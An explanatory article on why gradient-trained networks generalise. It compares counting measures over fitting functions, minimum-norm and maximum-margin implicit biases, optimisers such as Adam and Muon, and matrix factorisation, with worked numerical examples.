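# Why learning finds unusual solutions: how training selects among the functions that fit the data

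## The set of solutions and what makes one of them unusual

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what it does. It turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". The input passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes on a result.

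Nobody sets them by hand. Training does it, and training needs two things: a training set, which is a collection of inputs with the correct output for each, and a loss, which is a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones. Gradient descent starts from random weights, works out in which direction a small change of all the weights would lower the loss most steeply, and takes a small step that way:

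new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

Training takes thousands or millions of steps. Most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole training set. Large networks often end up fitting the training data exactly, meaning they get every training example right.

Such a fit is of little use in itself, because the correct outputs for the training set were already known. The aim is generalisation, which means producing correct outputs for inputs outside the training set. Researchers estimate how well a model generalises by holding back some examples as a test set. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a philosophical study (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), defines the generalisation gap as the difference between a model's error rate on the training sample and its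 probability of error on a fresh example from the same source. A network that fits the training set exactly has zero training error, so its gap equals its probability of error on a fresh example.

A network with more weights than training examples is overparameterised, and it can usually fit its data with any of a huge number of weight settings. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) write that some of these settings generalise well and others do not, and they describe it as a mystery that gradient descent often finds the good ones.

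### Weight settings and functions

A "solution" can mean either a weight setting that fits the data or a function that fits the data, where a function is the complete list of the output for each input. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, named the link between the two the parameter-function map. If Θ is the set of all weight settings and F is the set of all functions that the network can express, this map sends each setting θ in Θ to the function f_θ in F that the network computes with those weights.

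Many weight settings produce the same function. Swapping two units in a layer, together with all their connections, leaves every output unchanged, and a layer of 40 units can be reordered in about 8 × 10^47 ways. Changing a weight slightly often leaves every yes/no answer unchanged too. Some functions have enormously more weight settings than others. Because gradient descent moves among weight settings while generalisation depends only on the function, how settings map to functions can matter a great deal.

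### A table with 128 rows

Seven binary inputs have 2^7 = 128 possible combinations, so a table with 128 rows completely describes any function that maps them to yes or no. There are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38.

If we train on 64 of the rows, a function fits when it gives the correct answer on those 64, whatever it gives on the other 64. That leaves 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19. If we pick one of them uniformly at random, it has a 1/2 chance of being right on each unseen row, independently of the others. On average it gets 32 of the 64 unseen rows right, and about 97% of random picks get between 24 and 40.

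A function that gets at least 58 of the 64 unseen rows right makes at most six mistakes. Adding up the ways to place zero to six mistakes among 64 rows gives 83,278,001 such functions, or about 4.5 in a trillion of the 2^64 functions that fit. Exactly one function gets all 64 right. A learner that sees half the table and then gets 58 of the remaining rows right has found an atypical function, which picking at random from the functions that fit would almost never produce.

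*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) used this set-up, with 64 rows for training and 64 for testing. It compared neural networks with an "unbiased learner", which picks uniformly among the functions that fit the training rows. The unbiased learner did no better than chance on the test rows, as expected from the arithmetic. The number of functions that fit is even larger in real classification problems. With C possible labels and T test inputs, there are C^T ways to label the test inputs while fitting the whole training set, so ten labels and 10,000 test images give 10^10,000.

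The score of 58 depends on which table is taken as correct. If the correct answers in the unseen rows were different, the same function would still fit the training data perfectly but could get a different score. Averaged over every possible correct table, all learners score 32. Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems. How well a function generalises therefore depends on the problem, and a learner beats the lottery only when its preferences happen to suit that problem.

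### Three ways to count

The figure of 4.5 in a trillion depends on an unstated assumption in the lottery, that every function has equal weight. A solution can only be called unusual relative to a rule for weighting functions, called a measure, and equal weighting is only one possible measure.

Another is volume in the space of weights. Fix a distribution from which to draw weights at random, usually a bell curve around zero. This is the prior over weights. The share of a function f is then the probability P(f) that a random draw produces it. To take the training set S into account, throw away every draw that fails to fit S. What remains is the posterior, in which a function that fits has the share

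P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the probability that a random draw fits S at all. One can sample from the posterior by guess and check: draw random weights, test them on the training data, and keep drawing until a setting fits.

A measure can also come from training itself, as the share of gradient descent runs from different random starts that end at each function. Mingard and colleagues write this share as P_SGD(f | S) and calculate it when the network first makes no training errors.

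The measures disagree even in a network small enough to work out by hand. It has one binary input x, one weight w and one added constant b, and it answers yes when wx + b is above zero. It can compute four functions: always no, always yes, copy the input, and reverse the input. Counting each function once gives each a share of one quarter. To measure volume instead, draw w and b independently from the same bell curve centered on zero. The answer at x = 0 depends on whether b is positive, and the answer at x = 1 depends on whether w + b is positive. In the plane of all pairs (w, b), the lines b = 0 and w + b = 0 therefore separate the four functions into two wedges of 135 degrees and two of 45. The distribution is the same in every direction, so each function's share of the volume is proportional to its angle. The two constant functions have the wide wedges and get 3/8 each, while the two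 that depend on the input get 1/8 each.

Suppose the training set contains one example, which has x = 0 and the correct answer no. Two functions fit it.

| Measure | Always no | Copy the input |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per function | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Volume of weights | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Training, stopped at the first fit | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| Training, continued indefinitely | 1 | 0 |

The bottom two rows follow from what gradient descent can change. With x = 0, the weight w has no effect on the loss, so only b moves. Half of the random starts have b below zero and need no training, and 3/4 of these give always no. In the other half, b falls until it is just under zero. The answer at x = 1 then depends only on the sign of w, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, so half of these runs give always no. The total share is 5/8. The usual classification loss keeps falling as the answer becomes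 more confident, so with further training b keeps falling until every run arrives at always no, which means the share depends on when training stops.

None of these rows is correct in general. If the right answer at x = 1 is no, the volume measure favours the function that generalises, but if it is yes, the coin toss would have been better.

The disagreement is much greater in larger networks. For a seven-input network with two layers of 40 units, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that the probabilities of different functions under random weights span some 39 orders of magnitude. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) finds that larger networks share the toy network's bias towards lopsided functions, which give the same answer to almost every input. "Always no" is only one of 2^128 possible tables, but it is common among random weights.

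This matters for counting arguments, which infer from "most solutions have property P" that "the trained system will probably have property P". In the example of the table with 128 rows, if each function counts equally, most functions that fit the data get about half of the unseen rows right, so a counting argument predicts that a trained network will too. The premise is a theorem, but the prediction is false for simple target functions. People have also made counting arguments about the goals of future AI systems, and their conclusions also depend heavily on the measure used to weight the solutions.

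### Networks that fit random labels

For a long time the standard answer to the puzzle was that a good learner has few functions to choose from. Statistical learning theory speaks of the capacity of a class of models, roughly its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels. When capacity is low, a perfect fit is unlikely to be an accident. In its simplest form the guarantee reads

error ≤ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m

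for a class of N functions, m training examples and a permitted failure probability δ. Put in 64 examples, a δ of 5% and a class of 1,000 functions, and the error of a perfect fit is at most about 16%. Put in all 2^128 functions of the seven-input table and the bound comes out at 143%, which excludes nothing.

Networks might still have a low capacity in practice if training reaches only a modest part of what the architecture could express. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with a random one. The new labels have no connection to the images, so one might expect training to stall.

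A version of the Inception image network with 1,649,402 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. With the same settings, it also reached 100% training accuracy on random labels, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the 10% expected from guessing. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without retuning. When the experimenters corrupted only a portion of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and test error rose steadily as the corrupted portion grew.

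Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples that each consist of d numbers. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is roughly 102,000 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the Inception network had.

Practitioners deliberately restrain memorising in several ways, such as penalising large weights or randomly cropping the images. These restraints improve test scores, but most of the generalisation remains without them. Zhang and colleagues got 89.05% on the test set with cropping and the weight penalty, and the 85.75% above with the restraints switched off.

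Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the experiment shows that the premise of the classical theorems fails, because the class of functions that training can reach is not small. The theorems therefore imply neither that the network will generalise nor that it won't, so the experiment does not refute them. Capacity alone cannot explain why the network generalises on true labels, because it has the same capacity on random labels and does not generalise. Something else has to favour the functions that generalise among all those that fit the data.

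### Implicit bias and architectural bias

There are two main candidates for that something. One is implicit bias, which *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes as the prevailing view. On this account, the training procedure favors some solutions over others that fit equally well. Its starting point and update rule lead it to a particular kind of solution, even though nothing in the loss favors that kind. In the one-input network, for example, b keeps falling and every run ends at the same one of the two fitting functions.

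The rival account is architectural bias, a preference for certain functions that exists before training. Random weights produce some functions far more often than others, and if those functions suit the data, almost any method that finds a fit will find a good one. Valle Pérez and colleagues argued for this in 2018. They noted that networks also generalise when trained by other methods, even some that use no gradients, and that plain gradient descent and SGD differ in test performance by a few percent at most. That small difference rules out only SGD's random batches as the main cause of good generalisation, because plain gradient descent could have an implicit bias of its own.

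The random-label experiments suggest that the architecture matters. A plain network of three layers with 512 units each had about as many weights as Inception and also fitted the random labels perfectly, but when trained on true labels it classified only 52.39% of the test images correctly. Both networks were trained by SGD. However, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of SGD, because SGD can prefer different functions in different architectures.

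The two accounts make different predictions about the posterior P(f | S). If architectural bias explains generalisation, most of the posterior already lies on functions that generalise, which is the volume hypothesis, and P_SGD(f | S) resembles the posterior. If implicit bias explains generalisation, the posterior lies mostly on functions that generalise badly, and training finds the exceptions. A mixture of the two is also possible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) argue in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of the seven-input study, that the two distributions agree to a first approximation and that SGD may still contribute a useful bias of its own.

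Guess and check is the obvious test of whether networks still generalise without gradient descent. It needs 1/P(S) draws on average to find one that fits. If all functions of the seven-input table were equally likely, fitting 64 rows would take 2^64 guesses on average. Architectural bias can greatly lower that number when random weights favour the target function, but literal guessing soon becomes impossible for larger training sets, so researchers have turned to proofs in simpler models and indirect estimates of volume.

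## Linear models: which line or separator gradient descent picks

A linear model gives each input number a weight and adds up the products, so its prediction for an input x is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Linear models are simple enough that we can describe the whole set of solutions and prove which one training reaches. Different weights always give different functions, so "solution" can mean either the weights or the function. An overparameterised linear model usually has infinitely many solutions.

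### Regression and the smallest solution

In regression the correct outputs are numbers. The usual loss is half the sum of the squared errors, ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², and its gradient is

Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The bracket is a single number, the error on example i, so a gradient step only adds a multiple of each training input to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they remain a sum of multiples of the training inputs at every step, which means they stay in the span of those inputs.

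This determines where training ends. Suppose gradient descent converges to a solution w*, as it does whenever the step size is small enough. Take any other solution w′ and let v = w′ − w*. Both solutions predict yᵢ on example i, so v·xᵢ = 0 for every i, which means that v is at right angles to every training input. Since w* is a sum of multiples of those inputs, v is also at right angles to w*, and Pythagoras gives

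|w′|² = |w*|² + |v|²

where |w| is the Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of a vector. Every other solution is therefore longer than w*. Gradient descent from zero ends at the smallest-norm solution, although nothing in the loss penalises length. SGD ends there too if it reaches zero loss, because a step on a small batch also adds only multiples of training inputs.

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) prove in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* that gradient descent from any starting point ends at the solution nearest to that point.

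With a single training example, whose input is (1, 2) and correct output is 5, the solutions form the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. At (0, 0) the error is −5, so a step of size 0.1 moves the weights to (0.5, 1). The next step moves them to (0.75, 1.5), and each further step halves the remaining distance to (1, 2), the point on the line closest to the origin.

Two other procedures fit the same example but end at different weights. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction, up or down. Here both weights rise until they reach (5/3, 5/3). The other procedure is gradient descent with each weight expressed as a difference of squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and the u's and v's trained from very small starting values. It ends close to (0, 2.5), a sparse solution, meaning that most weights are zero or nearly zero.

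| Procedure | End point | Euclidean length | Sum of absolute weights | Largest absolute weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 3 | 2 |
| Difference of squares, tiny start | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sign descent from zero | (5/3, 5/3) | 2.36 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

Each procedure ends at the smallest solution on the line, where size means the ℓ2 norm (Euclidean length) for one, the ℓ1 norm (sum of absolute values) for another, and the ℓ∞ norm (largest absolute value) for the third. For sign descent, this is guaranteed only with a single example, because with several the gradient's signs can change during training.

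### A random solution and a random start

How unusual is the smallest-norm solution by volume of weights? Let the prior give each weight an independent draw from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Literal guess and check would never finish, because a random draw satisfies an exact equation with probability zero, but we can restrict the prior to the solution set directly. The data fix the part of w that lies in their span and leave the rest alone. A posterior draw is therefore

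w = w* + z

where z is a standard bell-curve draw in the directions at right angles to the data.

For the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 there is only one free direction, and most draws land within a unit or two of (1, 2). With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, there are 900 free directions, and the length of z is close to √900 = 30, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. So nearly every random solution lies about 30 units from the smallest-norm solution. The probability that a draw falls within 15 units of it is less than 1 in 10^124.

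Gradient descent from zero ends at the point where the posterior density is highest, but this solution is extremely atypical of draws from the posterior because there is very little volume near it. The volume of a ball in 900 dimensions grows as the 900th power of its radius. This growth outweighs the decline in density until the distance from the peak reaches about 30, so most draws lie about that far away.

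If we draw the starting weights from the prior instead of setting them to zero, one run of gradient descent gives one exact draw from the posterior. Gradient steps change only the part of the weights in the span of the data, and training moves that part to w*. The rest keeps its starting value z, a standard normal draw in the 900 free directions. The weights therefore end at w* + z, which has the same distribution as the posterior.

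The two cases use the same algorithm, loss and data, and differ only in their starting weights. More generally, if the starting weights have standard deviation s, the end point lies about 30s from w* and is an exact draw from the posterior for a prior with the same standard deviation. With s = 0.01, the distance is 0.3. Such an end point is typical under the narrow prior but very atypical under the standard one, so a claim that gradient descent finds typical solutions needs to specify both the start and the prior. This exact match with the posterior depends on the model being linear. For nonlinear networks, we have to test experimentally how closely SGD resembles posterior sampling.

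### When the smallest solution predicts well

A solution with small weights can still be inaccurate. In the setting with 1,000 weights, suppose that the correct outputs come from true weights β drawn from the prior, and that all inputs have independent standard normal entries. The expected squared error of a solution w on a new input is then |w − β|². The smallest-norm solution matches β within the span of the training inputs and is zero in the remaining directions, so its expected error is about 900. A posterior draw has an unrelated random vector in those remaining directions, so its expected error is about 1,800. Predicting zero for every input gives an expected error of 1,000.

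A typical solution does worse here than always predicting zero. The smallest-norm solution is the posterior mean, so it has the lowest expected squared error of any predictor, but it barely beats predicting zero. This is because β is spread evenly across all 1,000 directions, and 100 examples determine only a tenth of it.

Noise in the training labels adds a further difficulty, because a model that fits the data exactly also fits the noise. For inputs of this kind, noise of variance σ² adds

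σ² × n / (d − n − 1)

to the expected error of the smallest-norm solution, with n examples and d weights. With 100 examples and 110 weights this is about 11σ². There are barely enough weights to fit the noise, and doing so takes very large ones. With 1,000 weights it falls to 0.11σ², since the model can now spread the adjustment thinly over many directions. More weights reduce the damage from noise, but if all directions are alike they also dilute the signal.

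Benign overfitting is the name for the case in which a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts nearly as well as possible. It requires directions of unequal strength. Suppose that the inputs have a few strong directions, which carry the signal, and a very large number of weak ones, which carry none. Let T be the total variance of the weak directions. The weak parts of any two training inputs are nearly at right angles, and each has squared length of about T. Using the weak weights to make up an error eᵢ on every example therefore adds about Σeᵢ²/T to the squared length of the solution. The smallest-norm solution keeps the total as low as possible, so its strong weights approximately minimise

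Σ eᵢ² + T × |w_strong|²

where eᵢ is the error left by the strong weights alone. This is ridge regression, a standard method that trades accuracy on the training set against the size of the weights, with T as the strength of the penalty. The weak directions then supply whatever is missing on each training example. On a fresh input they contribute almost nothing, because its weak part is nearly at right angles to those of all the training inputs.

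For a numerical case, take 100 examples with noise of variance 1. Let there be five strong directions of variance 1, each with a true weight of 1, and 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.001, so that T = 10. The expected error has these parts:

- 1 from noise in the fresh label, which no predictor can avoid
- about 0.04 because the penalty shrinks the strong weights by 9%
- about 0.04 from training noise in the five strong weights
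- about 0.01 from training noise stored in the weak directions

The total is about 1.09, compared with 6 for always predicting zero. The model has fitted 100 noisy labels exactly at almost no cost.

This calculation also gives the conditions the data must meet. The strong directions must contain the signal and be far fewer than the examples. The weak directions must far outnumber the examples, and none can dominate. Otherwise, fitting the noise again requires large weights. T must also be small compared with the number of examples times the variance of a strong direction. If we raise the variance of each weak direction to 1, T becomes 10,000 and the strong weights shrink to about 1% of their true values. Gradient descent from zero ends at the smallest-norm solution whether or not the data meet these conditions.

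### Classification and the widest margin

In classification, the model outputs yes when the score w·x is positive and no when it is negative. To simplify the formulas, we reverse the sign of every input whose correct output is no, so that a correct classifier gives every training example a positive score. The data are linearly separable if some w makes all these scores positive. The usual loss for two classes is the logistic loss, Σ log(1 + e^(−w·xᵢ)).

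On separable data this loss has no minimum. Once all the scores are positive, doubling w lowers it further, so training makes the weights grow without limit. The answers depend only on the direction of w, and one can ask which direction the weights approach. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

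where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and never grows faster than log log t. The direction of w(t) therefore converges to that of ŵ. This is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. It is the same boundary that a support vector machine, an older method, computes by maximising the margin explicitly. The theorem covers every starting point and any fixed step size below a threshold that depends on the data.

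This happens because the examples with the lowest scores dominate the gradient. When the scores are large, an example with score m contributes in proportion to e^(−m), so an example with a score of 10 contributes e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much as one with a score of 15. If the weights double, the scores become 20 and 30 and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, noticeably affect the gradient, and each step adds positive multiples of them to w. A direction that is a sum of positive multiples of the nearest examples, with all the others farther away, meets the conditions that define the maximum-margin separator.

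The same exponential determines how fast the score grows. With a single example, the score m increases at a rate proportional to e^(−m), so m ≈ log t and the loss falls as 1/t. The direction converges much more slowly. For almost every dataset, its distance from the limit shrinks as 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves that distance. As Soudry and colleagues point out, this helps explain why further training can improve a classifier that already makes no training errors, because the margin may still be widening when the loss is tiny.

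Unlike in regression, the starting point does not affect the final direction of w, because the growing part of w eventually outweighs the rest. Every run of the one-input network in the previous section therefore eventually reached "always no", which is the maximum-margin separator for that network's single example.

Convergence to the maximum-margin direction can take a very long time, though. As in regression, the part of the starting weights at right angles to the data never changes. If that part has length 30 and the maximum margin is 1, the part that grows during training has length about log t after t steps, so it needs about e³⁰ ≈ 10¹³ steps to reach the same length. A classifier that starts from large random weights may therefore stay far from the maximum-margin direction throughout any feasible training run.

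### Adam, Muon and other margins

The margin in this theorem is the lowest score divided by the Euclidean length of the weights. Other training methods maximise the lowest score divided by other measures of the weights' size. With a single positive example, (2, 1), every gradient is a multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent from zero moves in that direction. Coordinate descent, which at each step changes only the weight with the steepest gradient, moves in the direction (1, 0). Soudry and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, with small steps, coordinate descent maximises the ℓ1 margin on separable data.

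Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers in deep learning, gives (1, 1). For each weight, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and it changes the weight in proportion to m/√v. In the example, the first weight's gradient is always twice the second's, so its m and √v are also twice as large. The ratio m/√v is therefore the same for both weights, and they increase by equal amounts. The resulting classifiers disagree on some new inputs. For (1, −1.5), the gradient descent classifier's score is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, a yes, while the Adam classifier's is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, a no.

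Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam approaches the maximum ℓ∞ margin on any separable dataset, under mild conditions on the initialization and step sizes. If the step size shrinks as t^(−a) with a below 2/3, the gap to the best margin falls at least as fast as t^(−a/2), which is faster than the 1/log t rate for gradient descent.

The proof leaves out the small stability constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, that implementations of Adam add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, the denominator is nearly fixed and the steps are proportional to the gradient again. In the example, the direction then drifts from (1, 1) towards (2, 1). Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, observed both phases in simulations.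 They extended the ℓ∞ result to problems with more than two classes and regard the later phase as unrealistically far off for the constants used in practice. So although Adam with the constant maximizes the ℓ2 margin in the limit of infinite training time, the theorem without the constant is the better guide to training runs of ordinary length.

Batch size can also affect which separator Adam picks. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the maximum ℓ2-margin separator when it processes one example at a time, even without a stability constant. Signum, which uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, converges to the maximum ℓ∞-margin separator at every batch size.

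Muon, a more recent optimiser for language models, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix stretches space along perpendicular axes, and its singular values are the stretch factors. In its ideal form, Muon replaces every nonzero singular value of the gradient with 1, so it moves equally far along each axis. Fan and colleagues proved that spectral descent, the corresponding method without momentum, maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of the weights.

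Computing singular values exactly is slow, so practical Muon divides the gradient by its length plus a stability constant, then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that this approximation changes which separator Muon converges to. With any fixed number of polynomial steps and a positive constant, Muon converges to the same separator as gradient descent, the one that maximises the margin relative to the Frobenius norm (the Euclidean length of all the matrix entries). As the gradient shrinks, dividing it by its length plus the constant gives a very small matrix. Near zero, the polynomial roughly multiplies its input by a fixed number, so each step becomes a gradient step plus an error. The errors add up to a finite amount, while the weights grow without limit, so the errors don't affect the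 direction the weights converge to.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a matrix version of (2, 1), a single positive example with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The ratio of the two diagonal weights ends at 2 for both gradient descent and practical Muon, and at 1 for ideal Muon. Without the stability constant, but with the five standard polynomial steps, practical Muon's ratio settles between 5/9 and 3/4, which maximises neither margin. They could restore the spectral margin, for instance by using a simpler polynomial and letting the number of polynomial steps grow with the logarithm of training time.

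It is unclear how well this result applies to real training. The proof covers linear classifiers trained on the full dataset. In the example above, with the default constant of 10⁻⁷ and logistic loss, its conditions require a step size below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. These conditions are probably stricter than necessary, because the ratio still approached 2 in simulations of 500,000 updates with a step size of 0.05. Larger constants made the shift happen earlier. As with Adam, the direction the weights eventually approach may matter less than their direction when training stops.

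### Diagonal networks and the scale of the start

The difference-of-squares model is a diagonal linear network, in which each effective weight is a product of several trained numbers. It can compute the same functions as an ordinary linear model, so any difference in the selected solution comes from how the trained numbers produce the weights.

The two-layer case is solvable by hand when the steps are very small. Let every uᵢ and vᵢ start at α, so that all the weights wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² start at zero. For a single example, the gradient for uᵢ contains uᵢ itself as a factor. A value that is already large therefore grows faster, and growth is exponential:

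wᵢ = α² (e^(4xᵢR) − e^(−4xᵢR))

Here R is the prediction's shortfall added up over training time, and it increases until the model fits. With input (1, 2), the exponent for the second weight is twice that for the first. Starting from α = 0.01, the exponentials must grow large before the model fits, and by then the second weight is much larger than the first. Training ends at about (0.016, 2.492), near the sparse solution. Starting from α = 1, a moderate R is enough, so the exponentials still differ little when training ends at about (0.92, 2.04). As α increases further, the endpoint approaches (1, 2), the smallest-norm solution.

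The initial scale determines which kind of simplicity training favours, and whether that helps depends on the problem. Suppose only 5 of 1,000 true weights are nonzero, and we have 100 noiseless examples with independent, normally distributed inputs. The solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm still recovers only about a tenth of the signal. The solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm usually recovers all the weights exactly. Compressed sensing, a signal-processing method, relies on this. If the true weights are spread evenly over all 1,000 directions, favouring sparse solutions has no such advantage.

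Researchers first proved results of this kind for gradient flow, an idealisation with infinitely small steps. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extend them to ordinary gradient descent and SGD for any number of layers. For gradient descent, under explicit limits on the step size, they prove that the weights converge to a solution that minimises a known function among all solutions. That function is close to a weighted ℓ1 norm when the starting weights are small. Finite steps have the same effect as a slight change in the starting weights, at most proportional to the largest step size. Earlier work on deep diagonal networks needed exponentially small steps. When the weights instead form a product of two full matrices, training tends to favour matrices of low rank.

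### Where the simple rules stop

Practical networks also contain nonlinear units, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, w·x). The regression proof fails with even one such unit. When the correct output is zero, every w with w·x ≤ 0 fits, so the solution set has edges and is no longer flat. Two solutions can then differ in a direction that is not perpendicular to the data, so the Pythagoras step fails. An example also contributes nothing to the gradient when the unit outputs zero on it, so whether it affects the weights depends on the path training takes.

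*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier results at two extremes. If all the training inputs are at right angles to each other, gradient flow on a ReLU network ends at the smallest-norm solution. For general data, Vardi and Shamir showed in 2021, using three training points in three dimensions, that no comparable rule holds even for one unit. However, the distance from the start to the end point is still at most twice the distance from the start to the nearest solution. The difficulty comes from the flat part of the ReLU. A single leaky ReLU unit, which has a small slope below zero, still follows the minimum-norm rule because fitting an output fixes w·x exactly.

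Lai and colleagues studied cases between these extremes. Random inputs with very many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. For networks of one or two ReLU units, they proved that gradient descent on such inputs ends close to the smallest-norm solution with high probability. The distance between the two solutions is of the order of √(n/V), where n is the number of examples and V is the total variance of the inputs. They also proved a lower bound of the same order, so the two solutions are different. With independent inputs of variance 1, V is the number of dimensions d, and the theorem requires d to be larger than n². For 100 examples that means more than 10,000 dimensions, so the theorem does not cover the earlier case with 1,000.

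For classification, the margin result partly extends to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Under suitable conditions, gradient descent converges in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. In a linear model only the maximum satisfies these conditions, but in a network other points can too, so the margin may not be the widest possible. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, obtained corresponding results for Adam without its stability constant and for Muon, with step sizes that decrease over time. Their smoothness requirement excludes ReLU because it has a kink at zero.

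Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, describe the shape of the function that a wide two-layer ReLU network learns, without identifying a single smallest solution. The network is trained using SGD with added noise and a penalty on large weights. As the width goes to infinity and the noise then fades, the input weights of the hidden units line up along at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups. The learned function consists of flat pieces joined at straight folds, and a finite network could represent it. Because training includes a penalty on large weights, this preference for simple functions does not come from gradient descent alone. For wide networks without such a penalty, researchers have described the smallest-norm and maximum-margin solutions in detail,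 but when training reaches them remains largely an open question.

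## Filling in a matrix: a case where random solutions provably fail

A diagonal network computes each effective weight from its own few trained numbers. Replacing those numbers with full matrices gives matrix factorisation, a model simple enough that we can prove results about both gradient descent and random solutions.

The usual task is matrix completion. We have a table with gaps, such as viewers' ratings of films, and want to predict the missing entries. The known entries are the training set and the gaps are the test set. In matrix sensing, which is more general, each training example is a weighted sum of the entries of an unknown matrix W*:

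yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, W*⟩

Here Aᵢ is a known matrix of coefficients, and the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Completion is the case where each Aᵢ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

The known entries give no information about the missing ones unless W* has some structure, and the usual assumption is that it has low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. In a rank-one matrix, every row is a multiple of the same row, so an m × m matrix of rank one has only 2m − 1 free numbers instead of m².

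Matrix factorisation learns W as a product:

W = W_d W_(d−1) ··· W₁

The depth is the number of factors d, and the width is their inner dimension k. The function is the matrix W, and the weights are the entries of the factors. When k is at least the size of W, the product can equal any matrix, so the architecture excludes no function. Infinitely many weight settings give the same W, because multiplying W₁ by an invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse leaves the product unchanged.

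### One missing entry

Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has 1 and 2 in its first row, and 3 and an unknown x in its second. Every value of x fits the data. Three natural notions of simplicity give three different values for x. One uses the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values.

| Value of x | Smallest possible | Sum of squares | Nuclear norm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sum of squares | 14 | 5.10 | 2 |
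| 1 | Nuclear norm | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | Rank | 50 | 7.07 | 1 |

The middle row follows from an identity for 2 × 2 matrices. The square of a matrix's nuclear norm equals the sum of its squared entries plus twice the absolute value of its determinant. Here that is 14 + x² + 2|x − 6|, which is smallest at x = 1.

If we train the four entries directly, starting from zero, x stays at 0 because it has no effect on the loss. This matches the smallest-norm rule for linear models. If we instead write the matrix as a product of two matrices and train those from very small starting values, x ends close to 6, so neither procedure gives 1.

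Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, studied gradient flow from a balanced start, meaning that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ and likewise for every other pair of neighbouring factors. They proved that the determinant of W then never changes sign during training. In our example, a matrix that fits the data has determinant x − 6, so a run that starts with a positive determinant and fits the data must end with x at 6 or above. This rules out x = 0 and x = 1 for many starts, whatever their size.

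### Building the matrix one rank at a time

To see why a small start leads to 6, let R be the matrix of remaining errors, with a zero at the gap. With half the sum of squared errors as the loss, gradient flow moves the two factors according to

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀR and dW₂/dt = RW₁ᵀ

Each factor grows in proportion to the other, so growth from a small start is exponential. At first W is almost zero and R is almost equal to the known entries, which are 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 0 in the second. This matrix has singular values 3.26 and 1.84, so the part of the weights along its leading direction grows as e^(3.26t), and the other part only as e^(1.84t).

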